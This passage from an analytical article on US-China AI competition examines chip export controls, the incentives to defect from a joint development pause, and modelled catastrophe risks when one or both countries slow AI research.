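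The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited the potential destruction but let each side keep its deterrent. Self-improvement is harder to measure than missiles are to count, so the third rung would also need an agreed way to measure speed.

### Do chip controls help an agreement?

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in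 two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

How far China is behind depends on whether you compare AI models or chips. The scenario behind Gan's model puts the leader's AI models four to eight months ahead. Bessent says that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The first figure is a judgement, and Bessent was defending American policy. Both estimates could still be roughly right, because developers with worse chips can learn from the leader's ideas, as the follower in Gan's model does, or rent better chips abroad.

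Supporters of chip controls argue that a longer lead gives the United States more room to slow down. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on chip exports, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses alone can stay ahead for 12 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which would require cutting its computing power by about 44%, extends this to 13.5 months.

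Critics argue that export controls make the trailing country more hostile and more afraid of losing. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) calls it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. A government that sees the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind has less reason to accept an agreement that freezes the gap.

Gan's model can compare these two effects of chip controls. In the standard example, a joint pause can hold until month 18.9. Research capacity doubles every year, so chip controls that slow the follower's research by a quarter set it back about five months, and the pause could hold until about month 24. If the follower expects 45% of the control over the technology instead of half, it gains less from cooperating. With that change alone, the pause could hold only until month 10.8. With both changes, it could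 hold until about month 16, roughly three months less than without chip controls.

| Follower's expected share of control | Without the cut in computing power | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Month 18.9 | About month 24 |
| 47% | About month 14 | About month 19 |
| 45% | Month 10.8 | About month 16 |

The controls therefore help in this example only if they don't push the follower's expected share below about 47%. That is a small margin, but nobody knows how much a given restriction changes Beijing's expectations, and the dispute is partly about this.

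Export controls would be more useful to an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections. That offer may lose value over time. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they are trying to develop their own. Chips made in China would also be harder to trace through American sales records. But if Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, the offer could remain attractive for a while.

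### Companies and states

Companies and states face the same basic temptation to defect, but in different circumstances:

| | Companies in one country | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | About five frontier developers in the United States | Two governments, each responsible for its own developers |
| Enforcer above them | Government and courts | None |
| Visibility of progress | Regulators can demand access, and staff change employers | Satellites and spies can find large sites, but secret military work is hard to see |
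| What losing means | Lost profits or bankruptcy | Possible domination by a rival |
| Available punishments | Fines, lawsuits and loss of licences | Tariffs, export bans, resumed development and sabotage |
| Planning horizon | Often the next results or funding round | Lasting interests, but policies that can change with each leader |
| Risk of force | Very low | From sabotage to war |

The United States and China each have only one rival to trust, but a state has more to fear from losing than a company does. In the worked stag hunt at a 20% risk, a company with four rivals needs each of them to be about 82% likely to pause. A state needs its one rival to be 71% likely to pause if losing is worth −5 to it instead of −1. The example makes cooperation between two states look slightly easier, but it ignores enforcement. A government can raise companies' confidence in one another by punishing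 any that cheat, and no authority can do the same for both governments.

States also find it harder than companies to reassure each other. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in early December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, and a Chinese official could reasonably take that statement more seriously. A bankrupt company's staff can look for other jobs and its shareholders may own shares in the winner, but a defeated country has no comparable protection.

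Companies are easier to inspect than states if their government has the legal power to enter. The government can question employees and examine how a company uses its chips without exposing the findings to a foreign army. Giving another state the same access could reveal military secrets or targets, which has made arms control rare.

States can punish each other severely, but they already use those punishments for other purposes. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). These minerals are used in semiconductors and defence systems, so restoring the ban would hurt the United States. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. A tariff, like the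 threat of sabotage, can deter a country from cheating on an AI agreement only if the country can expect to avoid the tariff by complying.

Neither governments nor companies clearly have the longer planning horizon. Investors can press a company to show progress within months, while a state's security interests last for decades. But governments often make short-term commitments. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, and the latest suspension of the minerals ban lasts only two months. Short terms do little harm if both sides expect to renew, but if they doubt it, they could have little future cooperation to lose by cheating as each expiry date approaches. An American election can also lead to withdrawal from an agreement, as it did with the Iran nuclear deal.

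Mistakes between states are more dangerous because states might use force. A company that wrongly suspects a rival of cheating might resume training, but a government might sabotage a data centre. American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in early November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe military encounters. These contacts could help during an AI crisis, but the South China Morning Post reported slow progress even on a memorandum about preventing military accidents, a more familiar problem.

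### When only one country slows down

A rule that makes one country's developers safer can make the world less safe if the other country keeps racing. Gan simulates this up to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The results depend on whether the first country to reach that point removes the danger posed by the other, for instance by using its AI to stop that country's project.

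| What the countries do | Global risk of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and gives the freed computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
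| Leader pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

The follower races in every row except the last. Without a follower, the cap on monthly risk would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%. But the cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, with equally capable models but less safety research. Its contribution to the global risk rises from 13% to 47%.

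Requiring developers to use older models for AI research has a similar effect. The rule limits the speed of self-improvement, like the third rung of Amodei's ladder. If only the leader adopts it, the risk rises from 80% to 87%. This supports the claim that restraint is harder near the threshold, because a late slowdown by one country can increase the danger it was meant to reduce. However, neither rule increases the risk if the danger lasts until both countries finish.

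Other kinds of restraint lower the risk even when the leader acts alone. An early pause with more safety research works much better than a late slowdown because the leader gains safety knowledge before it builds its most dangerous models. But a 12-month pause uses up the leader's whole lead, and the follower overtakes it if it pauses any longer. The risk is 27% if both countries pause for 12 months and 29% if only the leader does. The follower's participation helps mainly by allowing a longer pause.

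Sharing safety research could also help before a joint pause. Suppose the leader pauses for 12 months and the danger lasts until both countries finish. The global risk is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Talks about testing methods could therefore be a useful start, as long as they lead to shared safety research that developers use.

### How each level depends on the other

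American companies could agree to slow down and still abandon the agreement because of a Chinese competitor. A law could stop them from cheating on one another, but the US government would impose one only if it believed that China was restraining its own developers. If the government needs to be 71% sure of this, as in the earlier example, and is only 50% sure, it will refuse to bind its companies even if all of them ask for a limit. China's leaders could refuse for the same reason.

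The agreement between the two countries also depends on their companies, because a government can't keep a promise that its companies break. Suppose China is 90% sure that the American government is sincere, but thinks each of five American companies has a 5% chance of cheating without the government's knowledge. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five comply is about 77%. So China can be only about 70% sure that the United States as a whole will comply, just short of the 71% it needs. Better inspections of American companies could make up the difference without any change in the American government's intentions.

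Neither government would have to go first if both passed laws that took effect on the same day. Each law could also release developers from the pause if inspectors found that the other country had stopped complying. That would protect a country from being the only one to pause, but one false finding could restart development in both countries.
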